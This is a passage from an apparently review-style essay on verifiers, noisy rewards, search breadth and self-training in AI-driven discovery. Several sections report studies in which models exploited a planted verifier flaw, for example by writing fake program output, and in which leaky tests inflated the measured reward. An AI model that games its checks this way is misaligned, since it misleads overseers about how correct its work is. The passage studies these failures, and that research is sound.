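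The same gap between finding a right answer and choosing it appears in real data. A small Llama model generated 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. At least one answer was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, as what a model could reach "given a verifier it will not have". That description is fair for most uses of models but not for formal mathematics, where a verifier is available.

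Iyengar also clarified how the limit changes as models improve. Stroebl and colleagues had measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which falls as models get stronger. The formula uses the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass, and this rises. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Both trends can hold because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every right program. At those false positive rates, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. On an open problem that even the strong model almost always gets wrong, it mostly loses this advantage, and the tests still miss more of its mistakes.

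Asking more judges had mixed results. On the MATH-500 problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to these judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger proportional increase than for right answers, and the final results hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fewer judges accepted the same wrong answer, and using nine calls instead of one improved the final results by up to 4.8 percentage points.

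How strict a judge should be also depends on the number of attempts. When a software agent had a single attempt at each task, filtering its patches through a model judge reduced its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent had no others to submit. A strict judge became worthwhile at about four attempts. A search for a rare discovery makes far more attempts, so its judge can be strict even if it rejects many good candidates.

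### Why training can tolerate more noise

Reinforcement learning needs right answers to earn more reward than wrong ones on average, so it can work even when some accepted answers are wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, January 2026) works out what this implies for GRPO, a widely used training method. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the training program makes answers with above-average reward more probable and the others less probable.

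A right answer earns a reward of 1 with probability t, and a wrong one with probability f. If a share w of the answers are wrong, the average reward is (1 − w)t + wf. The reward for right answers is above this average by w(t − f), and the reward for wrong ones is below it by (1 − w)(t − f). The direction of learning therefore depends on the sign of

J = t − f,

the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. According to the theory, accuracy rises towards 100% when J is positive and falls towards zero when J is negative. At zero it has no tendency to move either way. Noise that leaves J positive only slows learning down, so that with a J of 0.5 it takes roughly twice as long.

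To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
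| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. But the noisier runs were still behind when training ended after 1,410 steps, so the experiment does not show that they would eventually catch up. At the same J, false positives did somewhat more harm than false negatives.

Other experiments found a similar tolerance for noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters on programming problems. Its average score stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free result with up to 20% noise and within about two points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. J does not explain every result. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped, although its J was 0.4, at which the theory predicts slow learning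 rather than collapse.

The verifier that accepts 90% of right proposals and 1% of wrong ones has a J of 0.89 (the first rate minus the second), which is close to perfect for training. But in the search for a rare discovery, more than 99% of the proposals it accepts are wrong. J does not reflect this because it does not depend on p, the share of proposals that are right. A search delivers the accepted proposals, so each false positive is a false discovery. In training, each answer changes the model's probabilities only a little, and if the errors are random, they fall on many different wrong answers and partly cancel out over thousands of questions.

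However, training tolerates noisy feedback well only on problems that the model already solves reasonably often, so it may not find rare discoveries. In the equation that Rad and colleagues derive, the speed of learning is proportional to J × w²(1 − w)² divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When almost every answer is wrong, the speed falls roughly with the square of the success rate. With a J of 0.89, learning is over a million times slower when one answer in 10,000 is right than when one in two is, and it never starts if no answers are right. At that lower success rate, with groups of eight answers and a 1% false positive rate, 7.7% of the groups would contain an accepted wrong answer, but only 0.07% would contain an accepted right one.

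### When the errors are not random

A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time the model writes it, so the error does not average out. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this matters, registering the main hypotheses and analysis in advance. The experiment trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 MBPP problems in two ways. One version rewarded the model for passing the original tests, about three per problem. The other used about 105 extra tests per problem instead. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

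Many programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These false positives made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on problems where a check before training had found leaks, compared with 2.1% on the others. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives and found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests or other problems with the testing.

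Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the leaky tests, but on 292 problems outside the training set, the model trained with the stricter tests did better by only 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). So the leak greatly exaggerated the model's progress but did little harm to what it learned. This fits the theory, since the leaky tests still accepted right programs more often than wrong ones (J was positive).

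The models did not seem to learn to exploit the leaks. Their share of false positives started near its long-run level, and untrained models made the same kinds of mistakes. The share did not grow in two other small models trained for 800 steps either, though for one the test was too weak to rule out a moderate increase. Larger models with longer training might behave differently, because they could find weaknesses these models never found.

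The results are much worse when a model does find such a weakness. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their verifier was correct except for a planted flaw that made it accept any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and mostly still did the arithmetic. When it was "python", they learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi give one model's final accuracy as 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

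The initial false positive rate did not predict the collapse. A flaw looks harmless in an audit if almost no answers trigger it at first, but training rewards the ones that do, and they become more common until nearly every answer triggers it. The J theory would not predict the collapse either, because the flawed verifier accepted every right answer and so J could not be negative. The theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted, but here some were certain to pass and were much easier to produce than a right answer.

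Training reward will not reveal the problem, because it also counts the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of a model's answers at first, and 10% of those are wrong. Later it accepts 60%, and 30% of those are wrong. The reward has risen from 50% to 60%, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and right has fallen from 45% to 42%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that more feedback from the same verifier cannot expose such errors. A verifier could accept the same answers in two possible worlds, one where all of those answers are right and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so it would produce the same records in both worlds, and nobody could tell from those records alone which world is the real one. This result parallels the way N cancels in the formula for a search.

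An outside check can separate right answers from wrong ones when the feedback accepts both. In experiments, Moya and colleagues revealed whether some of the accepted answers were right and used this information to correct the training. In a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell, the correction reversed the trend. The proof assumes that nothing else is known about which answers are right. In practice, a researcher who reads the answers may notice something strange, but that is also an outside check.

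For discovery, a verifier's resistance to gaming matters at least as much as a low error rate. A search keeps whatever passes, so it also selects for proposals that exploit the verifier, even if the model itself never changes. The longer the search runs, the more likely it is to find a flaw that testing missed.

### A study in which stronger checks did not help

*Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, November 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which a stronger verifier did not lead to better results, contrary to what would be expected if feedback limits discovery. A small language model proposed rules for two practical problems, scheduling factory orders and deciding how much of a vehicle's computing to send to roadside equipment. In each of 100 sessions per problem, the model made 20 proposals, and a program generated 20 random ones for comparison.

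To test whether the model's advantage over random proposals would grow as the verifier became stricter, the researchers then applied three verifiers to the same proposals. The weak one did minimal screening, the standard one checked all the constraints, and the strict one added a stress test. Each verifier's pipeline selected the passing proposal with the best score on a training example and tested it once on a new example.

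For scheduling, the advantage was 0.28 points with the weak and standard verifiers and 0.38 with the strict one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). For vehicles, the advantage fell from 0.10 to 0.06, a decline that a later analysis found statistically significant (p = 0.0013). The weak and standard verifiers led to the same choice in all 100 scheduling sessions and in 99 of the 100 vehicle sessions.

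The study is good evidence that adding checks does not automatically improve research, but it mostly does not test the larger claim about feedback. All three pipelines ranked the proposals by the same numerical score, which was probably the most informative feedback in the experiment. The model also received feedback from the standard verifier in every session, so the study could not show whether better feedback would have led to better proposals.

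The three verifiers were not very different either. They rejected 0%, 1.7% and 10.9% of the scheduling rules generated to test them, and 34.8%, 35.5% and 36.1% of the vehicle rules. A stricter verifier is also not necessarily more accurate. In the vehicle problem, the stress test changed the choice in 23 sessions and improved it in only one. In one session, it rejected a rule that would have scored 0.524 on the new example, and the rule chosen instead scored zero. In the formula, extra strictness helps only if it reduces f by a larger factor than t, and the stress test seems to have rejected too many good rules.

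Chen and colleagues' setting also differs from a search for a rare discovery because usable rules are fairly common. With 20 proposals, there are few false positives to remove, so even a perfect verifier might help little. They used a model with only half a billion parameters so that others could repeat the study on an ordinary laptop. More accurate feedback may also bring diminishing returns in training. Gupta and Joshi cite an answer checker that was far more accurate than a standard one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 percentage points.

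In about half of the sessions, the proposal chosen from the random set had a better training score than the one chosen from the model's set. Chen and colleagues calculated that merging the two sets would have improved the scheduling results by 1.52 points over the model's proposals alone (p = 0.0002), several times the model's advantage over random proposals. They conclude that the range of proposals matters more than the strictness of the checks. However, the merged set was twice as large, which may account for some of the gain, and merging did not help in the vehicle problem.

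## How the breadth of the search space limits discovery

A verifier can only select from the answers a model proposes, so even a perfect verifier finds nothing if the model never proposes a correct one. How often the model proposes a correct answer depends on how many answers are possible and how good its guesses are.

### Raw size and effective size

Gwern's loop of random pairs illustrates how large a search space can be. A million facts form about 5 × 10^11 pairs. A program that checked one pair per second would need almost 16,000 years to finish.

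A good searcher reduces the effective size of a search space by favouring promising candidates. Suppose 1,000 of 500 billion possible pairs would lead to a discovery. Random picking finds one of them about once in 500 million tries. A model that gives those 1,000 pairs a combined probability of 1% finds one about once in 100 tries. The raw size of the space is the same, but its effective size, which is one divided by the probability of proposing a pair that leads to a discovery, is five million times smaller for the model.

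A model's coverage of a problem is the probability that it produces a good answer, and discovery is hard without it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, compared a base model with the ideal model that training could produce from it. For each possible answer, they divided the ideal model's probability by the base model's, and they called the largest ratio C. If the ideal model gives the right answer half the time and the base model gives it once in 10,000 tries, C is 5,000. A high C means poor coverage, because C is roughly the number of answers someone must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance.

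Their theorem applies to any algorithm that explores by sampling from the model, even if the algorithm can adjust the model between samples. Unless the verifier checks at least an eighth of all possible answers, the number of draws must, in the worst case, be at least a constant times the smallest of

C, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2).

Here d is the number of settings the algorithm can adjust, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model. The second quantity appears because a strong penalty keeps the ideal model close to the base model, which limits how large C can get. The third is the effort needed to try adjustments blindly.

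The proof assumes a single right answer that the algorithm doesn't know and to which the base model gives very little probability. The algorithm can sample until it finds that answer, which takes about C samples. Or it can adjust the model to make the answer likely, but this works only if it moves the parameters in almost exactly the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. The theorem covers a simplified model in which only the last layer changes, and an algorithm that learns about answers only by sampling them, so the bound doesn't apply to an algorithm that could work out the answer from the problem itself.

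Poor coverage increases the computing needed, but not necessarily the number of checks. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that draws many pairs of answers and sends a pair to the verifier only if it differs enough from those already checked, so the number of draws grows with C but the number of checks does not. This would be most valuable where each check is a week-long experiment. The method relies on the assumption that an answer's reward is a simple function of features available to the algorithm, so that a few results predict many others.

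### How partial feedback shrinks the search

Suppose a solution needs 20 unusual steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It gets the whole solution right with probability 10^-20, so at a million tries per second, finding the solution would take about three million years on average. If a verifier can check each step as soon as the model writes it, each step takes ten tries on average and the whole solution takes 200.

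If a model has probability q of getting each step of an H-step solution right, it needs about 1/q^H tries when the verifier checks only the finished solution, a number that grows exponentially with H. When the verifier checks every step, the model needs about H/q tries, which grows linearly with H. If the checks are several steps apart, the number of tries is in between.

| Steps between checks | Average number of tries |
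|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 400,000 |
| 10 | 20 billion |
| 20 | 10^20 |

The checks on individual steps can also be imperfect. Suppose they accept every right step and 1% of wrong ones, a single wrong step ruins the solution, and a strict verifier checks each finished solution. About 18% of finished solutions will be right, and the search will take about 1,000 single-step attempts. If the checks accept 10% of wrong steps, it will take about 40 million attempts, which is still a tiny fraction of 10^20.

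Feedback on parts of a solution reduces the effective size of the search space. Feedback quality and the breadth of the search space are therefore not independent explanations of why models discover more in some fields, and a field with good partial feedback has an advantage on both counts.

Foster and colleagues proved a related result. They give an algorithm whose running time depends on the ratio between the ideal model's probability and the base model's at each step, rather than on the ratio for the whole answer. When the ratio is at most 2 at every step, it can still reach 2^H for an answer of H steps, which is about a million for 20 steps. The algorithm does not need a verifier for the steps, because it can return to partial answers and learn from the final rewards which ones are promising. As before, they assume that how promising a partial answer is can be written as a simple function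 of features the algorithm can see.

Real checks often confirm less than the 20-step example requires. Lean can confirm that a lemma, a smaller result meant to help prove a theorem, is true, but not that it actually helps. A model could therefore prove many lemmas without getting any closer to the theorem. Even a score that measures progress, like FunSearch's, can mislead the search if the best solution is very different from the ones that score almost as well.

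### When thinking can replace testing

In an unfinished draft, *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham compares innovation to exploring a hidden landscape. Each location is a possible design, and its height is the cost of using that design. The explorer wants the lowest point but learns a location's height only by testing it. The benefit of intelligence depends on the shape of the landscape.

In a random landscape, the height of each design is independent of the others, so testing one design gives no information about any other. After N tests, the chance that the next design beats all the earlier ones is 1/(N + 1), however clever the explorer is. On average, a thousand tests produce seven or eight records, and a million tests produce only about 14. Cunningham's examples of random landscapes include finding new species, finding planets and mapping a genome.

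In a rugged landscape, nearby locations have similar heights, but the height of one location is little help in predicting the height of a distant one. Cunningham models this as a random walk, where the best estimate for an untested location depends only on its nearest tested neighbours. If the cost is 10 at setting 0 and 6 at setting 4, the best estimate at setting 3 is 7, on the straight line between them. Anyone can do that calculation, so testing is again the bottleneck.

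A regular landscape has a deeper structure that makes results from one place informative about places far away. For example, an engineer can use Newton's mechanics to predict whether a bridge will stand before it is built. Cunningham expects AI to help most in such landscapes and gives protein folding and the search for candidate drugs as examples.

Thinking can replace testing to the extent that known results predict unknown ones, which is often hard to judge in advance. The shape of a protein depends largely on its sequence, but before AlphaFold biologists had to find most shapes by experiment because they could not predict them well from the sequence. A field that looks random today may likewise have a structure that nobody has found. A model may also see a pattern in old results that does not extend to new ones, and only a test will reveal the error.

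### Many proposals, few directions

A model can write thousands of proposals and still explore very little if they are mostly versions of the same few ideas. Researchers have measured this with a formula that ecologists use to count species. If p_i is the share of the proposals that belong to kind i, the effective number of kinds is

e^(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Ten equally common kinds of proposal give an effective number of 10. If one kind makes up 90% of the proposals and another makes up 10%, the effective number is 1.38.

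The same formula works for proposals that overlap. In *Discovery under Hypothesis Redundancy*, Xia and Wang (2026) applied it to predictors, the formulas that investors use to predict which stocks will do well. They used the correlations between predictors to divide the total variation among independent directions, and set p_i to each direction's fraction of the total. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.8, one direction has 90% of the variation and the other has 10%, so the two count as 1.38 predictors. For 100 predictors tested on 5,647 Chinese stocks, the effective number was 28.6.

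Xia and Wang argue that recombining existing formulas produces less as this redundancy grows, and that a language model can then help by proposing something from outside the set. They say this works only if the existing proposals are redundant, the new one differs from them, and the difference is relevant to the target. To test the last condition, they simulated data in which the useful signal lay in directions that the existing formulas barely covered, then compared four ways of choosing the ideas from which a search starts.

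| Starting ideas | Distance from existing formulas | Alignment with the target | Useful formulas found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random mixtures of neglected formulas | 0.69 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| Neglected formulas that correlate with the target | 0.69 | 0.47 | 12.3 |
| The hidden signal itself | 0.70 | 0.89 | 15.0 |

The random ideas were the most novel but almost completely useless, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to the direction of any particular target. The guided ideas did better because the searcher already had some feedback about the target.

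The evidence that language models supply such guidance is weaker. In the search for share formulas, combining a language model with systematic recombination produced 19 acceptable formulas, which is only the sum of the 9 and 10 that the two methods found separately. A conventional search program recovered 64% of the 158 hidden equations in a benchmark on its own and 63% with a language model's help. The help fixed 25 of the program's 46 worst failures, but since the overall rate did not rise, it must have worsened results on other equations.

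Language models also tend to repeat themselves. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a list of 273 concepts and methods from research on language models and asked it, in 300 separate conversations, to combine three of them into a novel but feasible project. The effective number of distinct ideas, allowing for partial overlaps, was 56.5. When Claude produced all 300 in one conversation and could see its earlier answers, the number rose to 197.9. Much of the repetition therefore came from starting afresh each time, as simple resampling does.

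Models' factual writing is similarly narrow. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each, and grouped the resulting 69.5 million claims by meaning. Nearly all the models produced less varied claims than the first 20 pages of a web search. Models working from memory produced an effective number of about 1,055 claims per topic, and giving them web pages added about 739. Newer models mostly produced more varied claims than older ones, but larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones.

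This kind of variety is only loosely related to discovery. The count includes false claims, and the topics were familiar ones, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, where a model has little reason to look for unusual answers. If variety alone determined discovery, small models would discover more than large ones. But different model families made rather different claims, which suggests that combining families is an easy way to widen a search. Training by reward can narrow a model's range further.

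### Stopping at the first good answer

A searcher that receives feedback must also decide when to improve its best answer and when to look elsewhere. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models handle this choice in three small games. In each game, a model has a fixed number of queries, and its score is the best result it finds.

In one game, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In another, it explores a tree where some branches offer good rewards early and then level off, while others start badly and end well. In the third, it sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition, which requires four particular switches to be set correctly, and those switches affect nothing else. Getting three of the four right doesn't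 raise the score, so the model can find the combination only by trying very different settings.

Each game had a rival program a few lines long. In the game with switches, the program used half of its queries to try random settings, then made small changes to the best one. With 48 queries, it tried 24 random settings, which gave it a 79% chance of including the right combination of the four switches.

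The table shows GPT-5's results with 48 queries, as a share of the highest possible score. In the parallel version, the queries were split into four separate runs of 12, and only the best result counted.

| Game | GPT-5, one run | GPT-5, four parallel runs | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden peak | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Tree | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Switches | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

All ten model configurations scored below the simple programs on every game. JafariRaviz and colleagues examined failed runs by a small Qwen model and found that it had settled on an early result and spent most of its remaining queries nearby. It searched around a low hill, followed a bad branch to the end, or changed only a few switches at a time.

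Splitting the queries among parallel runs usually helped, although in principle one well-planned run could make all the same queries and do just as well. The benefit comes from starting afresh. Suppose a run with all 48 queries has a 20% chance of success, and that this chance grows only with the square root of the number of queries. A run with 12 queries then has a 10% chance, and four such runs have a 34% chance that at least one succeeds. Replacing the history with regular summaries that identified unexplored regions also helped. With six summaries, the small Qwen model's score on the hidden peak rose from 0.33 to 0.62.

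These results probably understate what current models can do. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and a model that can write and run code could use the rival program. But more reasoning did not reliably help the smaller models. GPT-5 mini scored lower on all three games with medium reasoning than with minimal reasoning.

A low score can also mean that a model explored well but did not use what it learned. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, measured these two abilities separately in mazes and grids of rooms containing rewards. After each round, a program calculated the best score possible from what the model had seen so far. If the highest possible score is 15, the model's knowledge would allow 12, and it scores 3, then it lost 3 points to incomplete exploration and 9 to not using what it knew. Losing those 9 points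 may be reasonable while the model is still exploring. Most models left a lot unexplored, especially in larger environments, but those with stronger reasoning tended to explore better.

Newer models have done well in a search with exact and immediate scores. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) tested 16 models on 55 puzzles from TIS-100, a game in which players write programs for a network of tiny processors. Each program gets separate scores for speed, the number of processors used and the number of instructions, so a puzzle can have several best solutions that trade one score against another. Players had been improving their solutions for a decade. The models were given the manual but not the players' records, and they had 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle. They found 133 new best trade-offs across 18 of the puzzles, including three outright speed records.

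Within days, players had improved on most of the models' programs. The models had found good regions of the search space that the players had missed, but had not found better programs nearby. The short time limit may partly explain this. On the other 37 puzzles, the models found nothing new.

### Looking where researchers do not

Artiles and colleagues tried to widen the search. They argue that models trained on the literature tend to propose what researchers would soon have thought of anyway. Their system searches for combinations of ideas that make sense but no existing group of researchers is likely to come up with.

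They began by breaking 16,068 papers on language models into the 273 concepts and methods that they had also given to Claude. One small model learned which of these tend to appear together in a paper, which gives a score for coherence. Another learned to match combinations to authors based on the authors' other work, which shows how available an idea is to the research community. The system then scored all 3,353,896 combinations of three with

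(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

with both scores put on a common scale and β set to 0.7. Claude wrote up the 300 highest-scoring combinations as short proposals.

The system's effective number of distinct ideas was 225.2, about four times as many as Claude produced in separate conversations. Random combinations scored slightly higher, at 250.4, but many of them made little sense together. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave the system's proposals and Claude's own the same average quality rating, 4.03. Random combinations averaged 3.75, perhaps because Claude had written those up too and could make almost anything sound reasonable. Each rater saw only one idea per method, so the study was too small to detect modest differences.

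When an automated research program developed ten of Claude's ideas into reports, the number centred on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, rose from two to eight. None of the system's ten ideas shifted toward interpretability. A wide range of starting ideas may therefore not be enough if later work keeps returning to familiar subjects.

Artiles and colleagues also tested whether the scores could predict later research. They rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and ranked 1,143,135 combinations of three ideas. With coherence alone, the top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in papers from 2025, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Only 29 of those were new, meaning that no earlier paper had used all three ideas, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Setting β to 0.4 raised the number of new combinations to 40 but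 reduced the total to 453. At 0.6 the system found only 31, of which 16 were new, and at 0.9 it found none.

This is decent evidence that the coherence score is meaningful. The evidence is weaker for the most unusual proposals, because a paper published within a year shows that researchers did think of the idea. An idea that nobody pursued might be an overlooked opportunity or a bad idea, and the only way to find out is to do the research. The system also cannot invent a concept that isn't on its list.

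### The search for elliptic curves of high rank

An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, where A and B are whole numbers. Number theorists look for solutions in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions, and they have a standard way to combine known solutions into new ones. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed, along with a finite set of others, to generate all the rest this way. Whether ranks have an upper limit is a major open question. Quanta Magazine's *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record* (2024) explains how the search for curves of record rank bears on it.

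No computer could test more than a negligible share of the possible curves. Lecture slides by the mathematician John Voight define a curve's height as the larger of |4A³| and |27B²|, and give the number of curves up to height H as roughly proportional to H^(5/6). In August 2026 Robin Houston posted the equation of a curve of rank 30, which had been released anonymously a few hours earlier (post shared by Kevin Weil, 2026). The equation's two coefficients have 63 and 94 digits. In the form that Voight uses, the curve's height is about 8 × 10^196, so there are roughly 10^164 curves of that height or less.

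Checking a candidate takes less computation than finding one. To show that a curve has a rank of at least 30, a searcher needs only 30 solutions, and a computer can quickly confirm that they satisfy the equation and are independent. Showing that the rank is no higher is much harder, which is why mathematicians usually state records as "at least" a certain number.

People had this check for decades, and progress was still slow. The record rank for an elliptic curve stayed at 28 from 2006 until August 2024, when Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank 29, as Diehl recounts in *New Rank 29 Elliptic Curve*. Two years later, AI found curves of rank 30 and 31, according to *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* in the German science magazine Spektrum. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude took only days to beat the record.

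The search was possible because theory had already narrowed the space. A technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006 starts with a geometric surface whose slices are elliptic curves, nearly all of which already have a fairly high rank. A program then counts each curve's solutions in small, finite number systems, where curves of high rank tend to have more solutions, and closely examines only the most promising curves. This count provides partial feedback, since it takes little computation and usually rules out a curve long before anyone looks for 30 independent solutions.

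Claude searched much faster than people had, but it was a person who had worked out where to look.

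## What models gain by training on their own attempts

A model that could learn from its own attempts where to search would need less help from people. A well-known precedent comes from the board game Go.

AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) was given the rules of Go but no games between people, and started by playing random moves against itself. As *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and Simonyan) explains, a neural network estimated from the board which moves were promising and who would win. Before each move, a search program used these estimates to explore likely moves and replies, and usually chose a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game, which made the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero eventually won 100–0 against an earlier version that had beaten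 a human champion.

The rules of Go give an exact result for every game, so the verifier that scored AlphaGo Zero's games made no mistakes. Its search found better moves than its network would have made alone, so the network always had something to learn from. AlphaGo Zero also played against itself, so its opponent was never too weak or too strong.

Except in special cases, a language model has neither an exact result to learn from nor a better player to copy. Lean can check proofs and test suites can check programs, but no rule book settles whether a biological hypothesis is right. A model can search by writing many answers, but someone or something must then pick the best one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points to another difference: there are so many possible texts that random ones would almost never earn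 a reward. Training therefore has to start from a model that already imitates people, and that model's habits limit what it tries.

A language model can judge its own attempts, which makes a closed loop, or it can train against an outside check.

### When a model judges better than it produces

In a closed loop, the model has to judge its own attempts, whereas in Go the rules determine who won. This can work only if the model judges answers better than it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a measurable definition of this difference, called the generation-verification gap.

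Let Q(f) be the average quality of model f's answers, such as the share that are right. A verifier g scores each answer, and a rule turns the score into a weight. The simplest rule gives a weight of one to answers above a threshold and zero to the rest. Let f_w be a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times its weight. The gap is then

gap(f, g) = Q(f_w) − Q(f).

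In a closed loop, f and g are the same model. Suppose it answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and as a judge it accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 24 wrong, so 57% of the selected answers are right and the gap is 17 percentage points. If training copies the selected answers perfectly, the next model will be right 57% of the time. The gap is positive whenever the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. This is also the condition for J to be positive in the theory of noisy rewards.

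Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from several families, using 128 answers to each question. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had almost no gap or a negative one, so selecting the answers they rated highest did not help. Larger models did better. With some ways of asking models to judge answers, the gap divided by the room left for improvement grew steadily with the amount of computing used in the original training.

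The size of the gap also depended on the task. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained anything, although checking a sudoku seems much easier than solving one. One model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and selecting among its answers raised that by 17 points. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point in every model from the same family.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) qualifies the trivia result. Eight open models trained on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. This gap between recognising and producing usually closed with more training on the same facts, and training on unrelated facts reopened it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, depending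 on how much people had written about each.

Self-training might help a model produce facts that it has only half learned, but it cannot supply a fact that nobody has written down and that does not follow from anything the model knows. A model's judgement can also be more out of date than its answers. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both versions as correct. Training a model on such judgements, with no outside check, could keep reinforcing claims that are no longer true.

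### How self-training sharpens a model

Training a model on its own answers gives it no new information, so it is puzzling that this helps at all. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the benefit comes from knowledge the model has but cannot easily use.

Suppose a model starts a proof with "Let" 60% of the time and "Since" 40% of the time. After "Let", it continues in one of two equally likely ways, so each of those proofs has a probability of 30%. After "Since", it always continues the same way, so that proof has a probability of 40%. A program that takes the most probable word at each step will start with "Let" and miss the most probable proof. Finding the most probable long answer can require an enormous search, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

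Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards the answers it scores most highly. The simplest score is the probability the model gives an answer. Across seven models and six tasks, they drew 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one, which often did better than picking the most probable word at each step. They then trained some of the models on the selected answers, which gave much of the benefit without drawing 50 answers each time.

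One form of this training, a kind of reinforcement learning, has an exact solution. With the logarithm of an answer's probability as its reward, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is 1, training squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 69% and 31%.

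Making a model's probable answers more probable is useful if its most probable answer is right and its mistakes are scattered, as with the chess model that learned to outplay the players whose games it was trained on. It is harmful if the right answer is rare. Suppose a common mistake has a probability of one half and the right answer has a probability of one in 10,000. The mistake is 5,000 times as probable as the right answer, and squaring the probabilities makes it 25 million times as probable. A model that can recognise the right answer may do better if its own judgement is used to score its attempts. But this method still usually depends on coverage, because the right answer has to appear among the samples unless the training deliberately explores.

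### Why closed loops level off

Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, selecting and training on school mathematics problems, with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models of every size. In the first round, the two smaller models improved partly because they learned to write answers in the required format. The smallest model became more likely to get at least one right answer in a few tries, but less likely to get one in many tries. Song and colleagues think the model may have failed to recognise some rare right answers, so that training made them rarer.

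Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this levelling off with two equations. Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about an ordinary answer, and U_v its uncertainty about the best answer it can select from several. Uncertainty here is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so lower is better. Over training time t, the two change as

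dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE,

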